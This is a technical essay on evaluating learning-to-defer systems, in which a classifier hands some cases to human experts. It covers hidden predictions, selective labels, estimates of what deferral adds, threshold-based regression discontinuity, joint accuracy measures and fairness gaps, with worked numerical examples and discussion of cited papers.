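Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows the true label of each case. But often a decision determines whether anyone learns the label. A bank learns whether an applicant would default only if it grants the loan, and a doctor may learn whether a patient had a heart attack only by ordering a test. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that learning to defer can't deal with selective labels because it needs true labels to evaluate the human decision-makers. This is a fair criticism of the standard training methods, but it is too strong for evaluation, since the same estimators can be used for missing labels if the conditions hold. The paper itself notes that cases the system predicts to be negative still reveal whether that prediction was right.

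Ulichney and Coston used this approach to estimate how accurate a model trained at one hospital would be at others. They used data from intensive care units, where a patient's outcome is recorded only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. They adjusted both for the missing tests and for differences between the hospitals' patients. When they simulated the outcomes, so that the true error was known, this combined method had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the first. With the real test results, adjusting only for missing tests gave a much lower estimate of the error for one heart marker at two of the hospitals than the combined method did. The true error there is unknown, so the real data can't show which estimate is correct.

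The situation is worse if the missing labels and the missing predictions belong to different cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn the true label only for deferred cases, once an expert has worked through the queue. Seen from outside, such a system's records would look like this:

| | Answered | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's prediction | visible | hidden |
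| True label | missing | available after review |

No case has both a visible prediction and a true label, so a black-box evaluator couldn't score any of the classifier's answers. The system's owner can look up the hidden predictions, and so could calculate the hidden score but not the selective one.

Sometimes there is no true label to observe, as when doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest and nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) compares predictions for such patients with experts' guesses about what would have happened, and uses ordinary measures for patients whose outcome is certain. This is probably better than leaving out the uncertain patients, but their part of the score measures agreement with the experts, so it would overstate the accuracy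 of a classifier that shared the experts' mistakes.

### Revealing some of the hidden predictions at random

Choe and colleagues propose a rule requiring vendors to disclose the classifier's predictions for at least an agreed share ε of the cases it defers. The evaluator needs to know that these cases were deferred. Without that information, the evaluator could still calculate ψ from the predictions, but couldn't tell how well the classifier does on the cases it defers.

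If the vendor reveals a random share of the deferred predictions, the evaluator doesn't need to learn μ₀ or π. The mean score of the revealed predictions estimates b, and c·a + (1 − c)·b gives ψ. This works with fixed thresholds, and it works for the radiologist who has read the notes because the draw doesn't depend on them. In that example, the classifier would have been right on 33 of the 50 scans the radiologist took. A random sample of them would average 66%, and 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.75, which is the correct score. The evaluator should make the draw, since a vendor could otherwise choose the predictions that turned out well.

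The main statistical drawback is a less precise estimate. Suppose A processes 1,000 cases and defers 400, with a hidden score of 0.80. The margins below are approximate, and the margin for ψ leaves out the sampling error on the 600 answered cases, which is about 0.01.

| Share revealed | Predictions revealed | 95% margin for b | Resulting margin for ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no estimate | ±0.20 (worst-case bounds) |
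| 5% | 20 | ±0.18 | ±0.07 |
| 20% | 80 | ±0.09 | ±0.04 |
| 100% | 400 | ±0.04 | ±0.02 |

Even 20 predictions reduce the uncertainty about ψ by almost two-thirds. The evaluator would need many more to measure the hidden score itself with any precision, or to compare demographic groups.

Choosing which predictions to reveal might reduce the number needed. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, studied a related problem, in which the labels are hidden and the aim is to estimate a model's average loss on its worst cases. In tests on loans with known repayments, he hid some of the outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them. When he chose the outcomes that would most narrow the range of possible values for the loss, he removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when he chose at random. Unlike random disclosure, though, his method requires assuming a limit on how far hidden outcomes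 differ from observed ones. An evaluator could get some of both advantages by revealing predictions at random, with higher probabilities for the kinds of case that matter most, and weighting each revealed prediction by one over its probability of being revealed.

Each revealed prediction also needs a true label, which may require a person's time. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, calculates how much review this takes for systems that approve or block payments automatically and send the rest to analysts. Deng's method also audits a random share of the automated decisions to check that they are still accurate enough. In simulated audits on one of three datasets, the software decided 81.3% of cases and left 18.7% to the analysts, but the audits raised the share they had to review to 43.1%. Auditing less would have saved work, but it would have taken longer to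 gather enough evidence to automate anything. Deng also proves that when labels arrive late, even random audits can't establish how accurate the decisions are today unless one assumes a limit on how quickly fraud changes.

Palomba and colleagues object that Choe and colleagues' assumption of random abstention is "impractical" for deferring systems. The objection is convincing if random deferral means letting the classifier decide cases it should have handed over. With the better expert, classifier B's system scored 0.92, and the expert was 30 points more accurate than B on the 40% of cases that were deferred. Letting B decide a random fifth of those cases would lower the score by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.024, and in a hospital the extra mistakes would affect patients.

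Random disclosure avoids this harm, because the expert still decides every deferred case and only the evaluator sees the classifier's prediction. The owner therefore has much less reason to object to it than to random deferral, but may still object to the cost of running the model on more cases, or refuse to share the results. A regulator or a large customer may be able to insist on disclosure. An evaluator without that power has to rely on the cases close to the deferral threshold, where answered and deferred cases are most alike.

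## How much does handing the case over add?

A hospital can know its classifier's counterfactual score without knowing how much its radiologist adds on the scans the classifier hands over. Palomba and colleagues study this by analyzing deferral the way medical researchers analyze a drug. In the *potential outcomes* framework, which statisticians use to define cause and effect, each patient has two outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference between them. For a scan, the treatment is deferral, the two outcomes are the radiologist's score, V, and the classifier's, S, and the effect is V − S. If the measure is accuracy, V − S is +1 when only the radiologist is right, −1 when only the classifier is right, and 0 otherwise.

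Medical researchers never observe both outcomes, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. Deferral is often easier to study, since the hospital can run the classifier on a scan the radiologist has already read. The average over the deferred scans is

E[V − S | R = 1] = e − b,

which is the effect of deferring defined earlier. It covers only the scans the rejector chose to defer, so it doesn't show what the radiologist would have added on the others.

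### Per case deferred or per case processed

Papers on deferral usually report the system's accuracy minus the classifier's, which, as shown earlier, equals this effect times the share of cases deferred. For CIFAR10H, the photographs with human labels, Palomba and colleagues report an effect of 0.265 when the system defers 10% of the images. The system is therefore more accurate than the classifier by 0.10 × 0.265 = 0.0265, or 2.65 percentage points. Out of 1,000 photographs, a person labels 100 and gets about 26 or 27 more of them right than the classifier would have.

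Both figures are correct. The 2.65 points measure how many more final answers will be right, while the 26.5 points are more useful for deciding whether a person's time is well spent on a deferred photograph. The effect can be calculated from the accuracy difference and the share deferred, as Palomba and colleagues note in their appendix. Their statement that system accuracy can't be used to quantify the effect is true only of system accuracy alone.

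If the evaluator does have the classifier's predictions on the deferred cases, the estimate is the difference between two means. For classifier A and the better expert in the earlier example, it is 0.10. Its precision depends on how often only one of A and the expert was right. With 40 deferred cases, the 95% margin is roughly ±0.09 if the expert corrected four of A's mistakes and made no new ones, but ±0.17 if the expert corrected eight and got four cases wrong that A had right.

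### Results on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on 50,000 artificial cases and four real datasets: 10,000 photographs from CIFAR10H, 10,000 galaxy images, 25,000 tweets that might contain hate speech, and 4,400 chest X-rays that might show a cloudy area in the lung. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing and set the deferral threshold for target coverages from 0.1 to 0.9. They also calculated the effect at a coverage of 0, where people answer everything.

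With 665 tests, some results would look significant by chance. Palomba and colleagues therefore divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 665 and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0000752. The table shows the most accurate method for each dataset at a target coverage of 0.9.

| Data | Classifier alone | System | Effect on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cases | 0.689 | 0.732 | +0.402 |
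| CIFAR10H | 0.939 | 0.965 | +0.277 |
| Hate speech | 0.878 | 0.908 | +0.295 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.832 | 0.850 | +0.179 |
| Galaxies | 0.843 | 0.853 | +0.096 |

The paper's text gives 0.265 for CIFAR10H, but its detailed results give 0.277. All of these effects except the one for galaxies pass the strict threshold. The effect for X-rays was largest, at 0.209, at a coverage of 0.8. The paper describes every effect on the first four datasets as significant, but the effects for the photographs and X-rays at coverages of 0 and 0.1 are only a few points and don't pass its own threshold.

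On the galaxy images, deferring often reduced accuracy. The classifier was right on 84.3% of the images and the human annotators on 74.3%, so deferring every image lowered accuracy by ten points. The effect was negative at every coverage below 0.7, and significantly so at 0.3 and below. At 0.8 and 0.9 it was positive but not significant, and Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation. The evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion, because a threshold this strict protects against false discoveries, but failing to pass it is weak evidence that an effect is absent. The ordinary 95% interval for the effect at 0.9, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 1 to 19 points.

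### A larger effect can mean a worse system

The effect per deferred case tends to rise as the system defers less, because a good rejector first defers the cases where deferring helps most. The CIFAR10H results show why the coverage with the largest effect isn't necessarily the best.

| Target coverage | Effect on deferred images | System accuracy | Gain over classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.277 | 0.965 | +0.026 |
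| 0.8 | +0.200 | 0.978 | +0.039 |
| 0.6 | +0.095 | 0.977 | +0.038 |
| 0.3 | +0.046 | 0.971 | +0.032 |
| 0 | +0.018 | 0.958 | +0.019 |

Reducing coverage from 0.9 to 0.8 sends about another 10% of the images to people and adds 1.3 points of accuracy, or about 13 points averaged over those additional images. Reducing it further to 0.6 doubles the human workload without improving accuracy. The average effect of deferring at 0.6 is still nearly ten points because it includes the images that were worth deferring. A positive average effect is therefore not evidence that the system defers the right number of cases.

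### Men and women

Palomba and colleagues also calculated the effect of deferring separately for male and female patients in the X-ray data. For men, the effect was significant at every coverage above 0.3 and reached 0.262 at a coverage of 0.8. None of the effects for women were significant. They conclude that it benefits male patients but not female ones.

This doesn't follow, because one group can pass a significance threshold and another miss it without there being a real difference between them. Showing that the groups differ requires testing the difference itself. The estimates for women are all positive, and at a coverage of 0.5 the estimate is 0.127, close to the 0.150 for men. The published p-values allow a rough test of the difference. At a coverage of 0.8, the effect for women was 0.145, so the gap was about 12 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14. At 0.9, the gap was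 18 points, with a margin of about 16. That is some evidence of a real difference, but it is the widest gap at any coverage and is far from passing the paper's significance threshold.

Even a real difference wouldn't necessarily be unfair to women. The effect is e − b, so it could be smaller for women either because the radiologists were less accurate on women's scans or because the classifier was more accurate on them. Only the first would be a reason to worry about the radiologists.

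### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

When the classifier's predictions on the deferred cases are hidden, the estimators from Choe and colleagues need some random deferral. For systems with a fixed threshold, Palomba and colleagues instead use *regression discontinuity*, a method that relies on the threshold. Psychologists introduced it in 1960 to study how public recognition affected students' chances of winning scholarships. Students who barely qualified for recognition were probably much like those who barely missed it, so the psychologists could attribute a sudden difference in their later success to the recognition.

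Suppose the hospital's system gives each scan a reject score K and defers it if K is at least 0.60. Scans scoring 0.59 and 0.61 should be about equally difficult. If the classifier is right on 78% of scans just below the threshold and the radiologist is right on 85% just above it, deferring adds about seven points there. In practice, the evaluator fits a line to the scores on each side, giving more weight to nearby cases, and measures the gap between the lines where they meet the threshold. If κ is the threshold, the gap estimates

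E[V − S | K = κ].

This requires a *continuity assumption* that the average scores of the classifier and the expert at each reject score k, E[S | K = k] and E[V | K = k], do not jump at κ. If the scans suddenly became harder at 0.60, the evaluator would mistake the change in difficulty for an effect of deferring. Palomba and colleagues see no reason for the classifier's accuracy to jump at κ, but suggest that the expert's might if people try harder on cases they know the system has deferred.

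The result applies only near the threshold because both kinds of answer are recorded only there. The classifier might be right on 75% of scans scoring 0.65 and 30% of those scoring 0.95, or on 75% of both. The gap at 0.60 could be seven points in either case, but the average effect over all deferred scans would be very different between the two. The method can't recover the hidden score or the counterfactual score without further assumptions. If the same classifier ran with several thresholds, perhaps because teams of content moderators had time for different numbers of posts, an evaluator could estimate the effect between the lowest and highest thresholds. The teams and their posts would have to be similar enough to compare.

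The evaluator also needs the reject scores, or at least the order they put the cases in, so this method still requires some cooperation from a vendor who withholds predictions.

The same method can also measure what the classifier contributes at a hospital where radiologists used to read every scan. In that case, the effect of giving a scan to the classifier is −7 points at the threshold.

### What the threshold effect is good for

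For someone choosing the threshold, the effect at the threshold is more useful than the average. Let s be the share of cases deferred, starting with the highest reject scores, and let t(s) be the effect on the next case in line. If the expert's accuracy on each case doesn't depend on how many others the system defers, then

σ(s) = ψ + ∫₀ˢ t(u) du.

The system score rises with each additional deferral while t(s) is positive and falls once t(s) is negative. At the best threshold, t(s) is therefore zero, and the system score is the same whether the classifier or the expert answers the next case.

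The artificial data support this. At a coverage of 0.2, Palomba and colleagues estimated a threshold effect of −0.356, so the system was deferring too much. Raising coverage from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the system's accuracy from 0.808 to 0.876, a gain of 0.34 per case returned to the classifier, which is close to the estimate in size. The effect was positive at coverages of 0.6 and above, and the system was most accurate at 0.4.

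On the real data, most of the threshold estimates were inconclusive. The systems' accuracy often changed little as the threshold moved, so the true effect at the threshold was probably small. The samples were also small. The X-ray test set has about 880 scans. At a coverage of 0.9, fewer than 100 of them are deferred, and only scans near the threshold contribute much to the estimate. Even with 100 cases on each side and accuracy around 80%, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 11 points, and the difference would have to reach about 22 points to be significant at the strict level. Fitting sloping lines instead of comparing two averages widens the margin further.

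Among the best methods for the four real datasets, the only significant positive result was for hate speech at a coverage of 0.9, where the threshold effect was 0.348. The estimate for CIFAR10H at the same coverage was also large, at 0.260 (p = 0.024), but there were too few data to distinguish it reliably from chance.

Several estimates for the galaxy data were significantly negative, but these are less trustworthy. Continuity can't be tested directly, so Palomba and colleagues looked for signs that it had failed. They moved the threshold to places where the decision-maker doesn't change, replaced the real outcomes with coin flips, and checked whether the number of cases jumped at the real threshold. Passing these checks wouldn't prove continuity, but failing them is a good reason to distrust the estimates. The galaxy data failed the first and third because most of the reject scores were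 bunched around one value, so a tiny change in the score could mean a large change in accuracy.

### Weak classifiers make deferral look valuable

The effect is e − b, so it can be large because the expert is good or because the classifier is bad. It is 0.30 when the expert is right on 95% of the deferred cases and the classifier would have been right on 65%, and also when those figures are 70% and 40%.

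The X-ray experiments include an extreme case. The two systems below used the same pool of human answers and the same target coverage, 0.8.

| | Asymmetric SoftMax | Realizable Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.512 | 0.832 |
| Effect on deferred scans | +0.887 | +0.209 |
| System accuracy | 0.632 | 0.870 |
| People reading every scan | 0.871 | 0.871 |

Both are joint methods, and the first has a much larger effect. But its classifier is right on only about half of the scans in a task with two possible answers, and its system is 24 points less accurate than the second method's. The expert's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an effect of 0.887 means the classifier would have been right on at most 11.3% of the scans it deferred. Reversing its answers on those scans would have made it right on at least 88.7% of them without any human help.

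The effect also depends on which images the rejector defers. In Differentiable Triage, one of the seven methods, the classifier was right on 90.9% of the CIFAR10H test images, compared with 95.8% for the human annotator. Deferring images at random would have given an effect of about +0.05. At coverages from 0.5 to 0.9, the effect was instead slightly negative, because the rejector deferred images on which the annotator was no better than the classifier.

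### When the other deferred cases matter

The potential outcomes framework usually assumes that one case's outcome doesn't depend on how the others are treated. Palomba and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote. The assumption is harmless for a classifier, but a person who reads a long series of cases may be influenced by earlier ones.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this with 226 people, who each sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. All three groups' images came from the same pools. The mostly smooth group recognised 62% of the smooth galaxies they saw, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% in the mostly non-smooth group. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves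 after giving the same answer many times in a row, though they call the evidence for this explanation exploratory.

Such lopsided sets are realistic. In the same paper, three deferral methods were trained on chest X-rays, only 3.21% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. The participants were members of the public who received no feedback on their answers, so the size of the effect may differ for radiologists.

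If the evaluator has both sets of answers, the average effect still accurately describes what happened, because the expert gave those answers while working through that particular set of cases. But changing the threshold changes the mix of cases, which may affect the expert's accuracy. Suppose a hospital defers 100 of every 1,000 scans and considers deferring another five, on which the radiologist is ten points more accurate than the classifier. Judged by the threshold effect alone, the change is worthwhile because it should add half a correct answer. However, if the new mix lowers the radiologist's accuracy on the original 100 by one percentage point, the hospital loses one correct answer there, for a net loss of half an answer.

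### When the expert's answer isn't final

Palomba and colleagues compare the expert's unaided answer with the classifier's. In some later systems, the expert and the classifier influence each other, which changes what can be measured.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, apply potential outcomes to the decision to show a person the model's advice. The two outcomes are now the person's score with and without the advice. Always showing the advice lowered people's accuracy from about 79% to 76% on a set of genuine and fraudulent emails, but raised it from about 77% to 85% on noisy photographs. They prove that the best policy is to show advice only where its expected benefit is positive and, if there is a limit on how often the system can show advice, to start with the cases where that benefit is largest.

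In a follow-up study with new participants, the researchers also calculated how accurate the final answers would have been if the model had decided every case on which it gave advice. For the emails, accuracy would have risen from 82% to 85%. The policy showed advice on only five or nine of each person's 20 emails, so overruling the model lowered accuracy on those emails by roughly nine points. For the photographs, the difference was two points and could have been due to chance.

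The information that comes with a deferred case also affects the expert's score. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, tested a fraud detector that chose one of three models as its expert and could give it additional data about the transaction. When the data were free, this option lowered the average cost of errors and fees from 0.273 to 0.244. An effect measured before a hospital gives its radiologists access to more of the patient's notes may therefore not apply afterward.

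An expert who is less accurate than the classifier can still be useful if the expert's errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high. Replacing the classifier's forecast with this model's could make the result worse, but subtracting the constant error would make the model's forecasts useful. On temperature records from the German city of Jena, using the internal forecast alone gave an average loss of 4.18, counting squared errors and fees. The best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged reduced this to 4.02, and a method that learned to correct them reduced it to 3.73, nearly three times the reduction. Part of that improvement may come from better choices about when to ask, but e − b would not include the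 benefit of the correction.

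## How should the classifier and the expert be judged as one system?

Patients receive the final answer whether it comes from the classifier or the expert, so the simplest joint measure is the system score σ. It is higher when more final answers are correct, regardless of how much of the expert's time they took. Other joint measures add a penalty for that time, cover every possible deferral rate, or include how well the system chooses which cases to hand over. These joint measures can rank the same systems in different orders.

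### Putting a price on each deferral

If each deferral costs d, the net score is

σ − d·(1 − c).

Mozannar and Sontag allow for a penalty on each use of the expert in their system loss and let it vary from case to case. When the score is accuracy, this penalty, d, is measured in correct answers. A hospital that would accept one more wrong label to save its radiologists 20 readings has a d of 1/20, or 0.05.

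The price can change which system is better. In one of their experiments, the task was to sort photographs into 100 classes. The simulated expert was right 94% of the time on 90 of them and guessed on the other ten. The table compares their joint method with the staged comparison of confidences. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | c | σ | Net score, d = 0.05 | Net score, d = 0.10 |
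|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.522 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.870 |
| Confidence baseline | 0.724 | 0.903 | 0.889 | 0.875 |

Out of every 1,000 photographs, the joint method gets 15 more right but defers about 202 more, so it is better only if d is below 15/202, or about 0.07.

Many hospitals would find it hard to choose d, but they know how many scans their radiologists can read in a day. They can compare systems at the coverage this workload allows.

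### Accuracy at every coverage

An accuracy–coverage curve plots the system score at every coverage. It starts at the expert's overall accuracy when coverage is 0 and ends at the counterfactual score when coverage is 1. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, which is the system's average accuracy over all coverages.

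The area under the curve of performance against coverage gives equal weight to all coverages, including ones nobody would use. In their chest X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag measured performance by AU-ROC, the probability that a scan with the condition gets a higher score than a scan without it. For detecting an enlarged heart with one of their simulated radiologists, the joint method was 0.032 better than the confidence baseline on average over all coverages. But the highest points of the two curves were only 0.002 apart, so a hospital free to choose its coverage would gain almost nothing from the joint method.

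How the designers produce the curve also matters. Mozannar and Sontag trained one network, ranked the scans by how far the "defer" output exceeded the highest label output, and deferred from the top of the ranking until they reached each coverage, so the classifier is the same at every point. If designers retrain the whole system for each coverage, every point may belong to a different classifier.

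The expert's accuracy may also change along the curve. Zhang and colleagues simulated people who warm up and then tire as they answer more cases. In a session of 100 cases, one of their example experts is, by their formula, right about 96% of the time after 20 cases but only 70% by the hundredth. For such an expert, a curve that assumes constant accuracy would overstate performance at low coverages, and a curve measured over a short session may not apply to a full day.

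They report that deferral beat the AI alone and the person alone at every intermediate coverage. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the system chose well which cases to defer, because the person working alone answered every case and so was the most tired. Part of the improvement over the person alone comes from a lighter workload.

### Credit for hidden mistakes

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, wanted a measure that could compare rejectors at different coverages without a full curve, which can be expensive to produce if every point requires retraining. Their *classification quality* is the share of cases on which the classifier either gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one:

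Q = c·a + (1 − c)(1 − b).

In their example, a classifier abstains on 20 of 100 cases. It gets 50 of the other 80 right, and 15 of the 20 withheld answers would have been wrong, so Q is (50 + 15)/100, or 0.65. If the classifier never abstained, Q would equal its ordinary accuracy, 0.55, so abstaining improves its decisions by ten points on this measure.

Condessa and colleagues treat the rejector as a second classifier that predicts whether the first one is wrong, and Q is its accuracy. They designed Q to compare rejectors on the same classifier, and they show how it relates to the penalty k for abstaining. A rejector that abstains on an additional share r of cases is better only if it changes Q by more than (2k − 1)·r. When the penalty for abstaining is half the penalty for a mistake, this threshold is zero, so the rejector with the higher Q is better.

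*Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), by the same researchers, interprets Q more broadly. It treats a classifier that can abstain as equivalent to one that always answers with accuracy Q, because both make the same number of correct decisions. But when a classifier withholds a wrong answer, someone else still has to find the right one, so the two are equivalent only if abstaining in such cases is worth as much as answering correctly.

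Choe and colleagues suggest a version for judging the classifier and an imperfect expert together:

Q_E = c·a + (1 − c)(e − b).

If the expert is always right, this is the same as Q. The table shows both measures for the three invented classifiers from earlier sections. Each classifier defers 40 of 100 cases to an expert, who gets 36 of them right.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
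|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual score, ψ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| System score, σ | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Classification quality, Q | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Expert version, Q_E | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Both quality scores rank B above A, although A is better alone and also makes the better system. The reason is clear if we rewrite the expert version as

Q_E = σ − (1 − c)·b.

Q_E subtracts every deferred case the classifier would have answered correctly. Suppose A would have got only 22 of its deferred cases right instead of 32. Every final answer would stay the same, but Q_E would rise from 0.62 to 0.72. So neither quality score is suitable for choosing a classifier or a complete system.

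Q measures how well a rejector finds the mistakes of one particular classifier. A's rejector does this badly. It lowers Q from 0.90, the value if A never deferred, to 0.66, because A would have classified 32 of the 40 deferred cases correctly. Deferring only A's ten mistakes would give a Q of 1.00. Deferring can still help when Q is low. A's rejector raises the system score from 0.90 to 0.94 because the expert is more accurate than A on the deferred cases.

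The expert version is a poor guide even to which cases to defer. A case contributes S if the classifier answers and V − S if the expert does. Deferring therefore raises the expected score only if

q(x) > 2·p(x),

meaning that the expert is more than twice as likely to be right as the classifier. Scan B from the first section had p = 0.60 and q = 0.85. Keeping it would contribute 0.60 and deferring it only 0.25, so a team that tuned its rejector to this measure would keep a scan that the ideal rule defers. In fact, it would never defer a case on which the classifier was right at least half the time, however good the expert. The difference σ − ψ is a better measure of what the rejector's choices achieve with a given classifier and expert, because it counts V − S on deferred cases and zero on the rest.

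Condessa and colleagues assume that the evaluator can see every prediction. When the deferred ones are hidden, Choe and colleagues obtain both quality scores from the counterfactual score:

Q = 2c·a + (1 − c) − ψ

Q_E = σ + c·a − ψ.

Every quantity except ψ is recorded, so ψ has to be estimated. If the estimate is 0.02 too high, both quality scores will be 0.02 too low. The estimate depends on the same conditions as before, such as some random deferral or disclosure.

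### Different errors for different groups

A joint measure can also compare groups of people, where separate scores for the classifier and the expert can be very misleading. Mozannar and Sontag trained systems to label 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They used a language model to guess which tweets were in African-American English, and simulated an expert who was equally reliable on those tweets and the others. They calculated the false-positive rate for each group, meaning the share of harmless tweets flagged as hateful or offensive. The gap below is the rate for African-American English minus the rate for other tweets.

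| | Accuracy | Gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 88.3% | 0.226 |
| Expert alone | 89.8% | 0.03 |
| System, confidence baseline | 93.2% | 0.449 |
| System, joint method | 93.4% | 0.294 |
| System, rejector told the expert's accuracy | 93.6% | 0.32 |

All three systems are more accurate than the classifier and the expert, but they also have a wider gap than either. The confidence baseline's gap is about twice the classifier's. A different simulated expert was less accurate on tweets outside the dialect and had a gap of 0.084, larger than the first expert's. But with that expert, the baseline's gap was only 0.15, smaller than the classifier's.

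In an invented example, the choice of which cases to defer can double the gap between two dialects, even if the system defers equally often in both and the expert is equally accurate in both.

| Harmless tweets | Dialect 1 | Dialect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Classifier would flag | 40 | 20 |
| Expert would flag | 10 | 10 |
| Deferred | 20 that the classifier would clear | 20 that the classifier would flag |
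| Classifier flags among the rest | 40 | 0 |
| Expert flags among the deferred | 2 | 2 |
| Flagged in the end | 42 | 2 |

The system's gap is 0.40, although the classifier's is 0.20 and the expert's is zero. The system also wrongly flags fewer tweets than the classifier alone, 44 instead of 60, so its overall error rate doesn't reveal the larger gap. This could happen if the classifier labels harmless words in the first dialect as offensive with high confidence but has low confidence in its mistakes in the second. The rejector then sends only the mistakes in the second dialect to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag's results don't show which harmless tweets each system deferred, so we don't know whether this explains the gap of 0.449.

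An evaluator therefore can't calculate a system's gap from the overall rates of the classifier and the expert, and has to check the final decisions group by group. This check doesn't require the hidden predictions, because the final decisions are recorded for every case.

### The perfect rejector

A deferring system always gives either the classifier's answer or the expert's. It can't be right on a case that both would get wrong. The highest possible score for a given classifier and expert is therefore

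E[max(S, V)],

which a rejector would reach if it always picked whichever of the two was right. For accuracy, this is 1 minus the share of cases that both would get wrong.

With the 90% expert, classifier A's system makes six mistakes in 100 cases, two by A on cases it keeps and four by the expert on deferred cases. If the other party would have been right on all six, a perfect rejector would raise the system's score from 0.94 to 1.00. No rejector could improve the score if the other party would also have been wrong on all six. The current score is the same either way, so the evaluator needs both the classifier's and the expert's answers to each case to know how much a better rejector could achieve.

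Real rejectors usually can't reach this ceiling, because they have to choose before anyone knows who is right. Suppose a group of scans look identical to the system, and the classifier is right on 75% of them. For half of these patients, the notes are informative and the radiologist is right 95% of the time. For the other half, the radiologist is right 45% of the time, so the radiologist's overall accuracy is 70%.

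| What the rejector knows | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The scan | Keeps every scan | 0.75 |
| The scan and whether the notes are informative | Defers the informative half | 0.85 |
| Who is right on each scan | Picks the right answer if there is one | 0.925 |

The last figure assumes that, within each half, the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's. If the rejector's only input is the scan, it can reach at most 0.75, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.925 should not be counted against it.

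In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They assume the classifier and the human are each *calibrated* for some way of grouping cases, meaning their probabilities match how often each label occurs within each group. A rejector then makes the best possible choices exactly when its grouping separates the cases where the human is more likely to be right from the cases where the classifier is. If the human also uses information the rejector lacks, even the best rejector does worse than one that had it, unless that information never changes whether the human or the classifier is the better choice.

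The more the human's skill varies from case to case, the more information the rejector needs about that skill. Nalisnick and colleagues observe that a rejector with enough of this information might make the human unnecessary.

Another kind of system merges the human's and the model's predictions into one. Hidden information is less of a problem in these systems, because the human answers every case and the answer carries some of that information. But this gives up the main saving from deferral, which is that the human doesn't have to look at every case.

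### When a team beats its better member

A deferring system does better than both the classifier and the expert only if the expert is more accurate than the classifier on the deferred cases and the classifier is more accurate than the expert on the cases it keeps. This is a higher standard than improving on the classifier. The systems in the hate-speech experiment met both conditions.

Even when the classifier and the expert both give calibrated probabilities, a system that combines them can be less accurate than either one alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into one answer to a yes-or-no question. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always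 follows the same party, except when another party is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

Following whoever is more confident is therefore not reliable. Here is an invented example with 100 scans.

| Scans | Classifier's probability of pneumonia | Radiologist's probability | Scans with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45 |
| 45 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
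| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose the classifier and the expert are both calibrated on the same 100 scans. Each gives a 0.9 probability of pneumonia to 50 scans, 45 of which show it, and 0.4 to the other 50, 20 of which do. Each is right on 75 scans. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so following the more confident one gives only 70 right answers. Somebody with past records of both sets of probabilities would notice this pattern and follow the less confident one when they disagree, which gives 80.

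Peng and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Calibration describes the classifier and the expert separately, but a good choice between them depends on how their mistakes coincide. Learning to defer can succeed because it trains on records of the expert's answers and the true labels together. The theorem rules out a guarantee for a hospital that installs a calibrated model and a fixed rule without first collecting such records. It describes a worst case, so it doesn't imply that simple rules usually fail.

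Much of the evidence on human–AI teams concerns people who receive advice from a model and then decide for themselves. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed two such datasets, the first covering 1,621 people. Some of them worked alone, and others saw a model's recommendation with an explanation but couldn't discuss it. On average, the people with advice beat both the unaided people and the model alone, but they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect selection between the two would have brought. On every question the model got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it. These figures measure how well people decide when to follow advice, not how well a trained rejector would choose.

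In the second dataset, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking with a language model. They averaged 55.5% correct alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that talking with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points, and talking with Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly by itself, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 39%.

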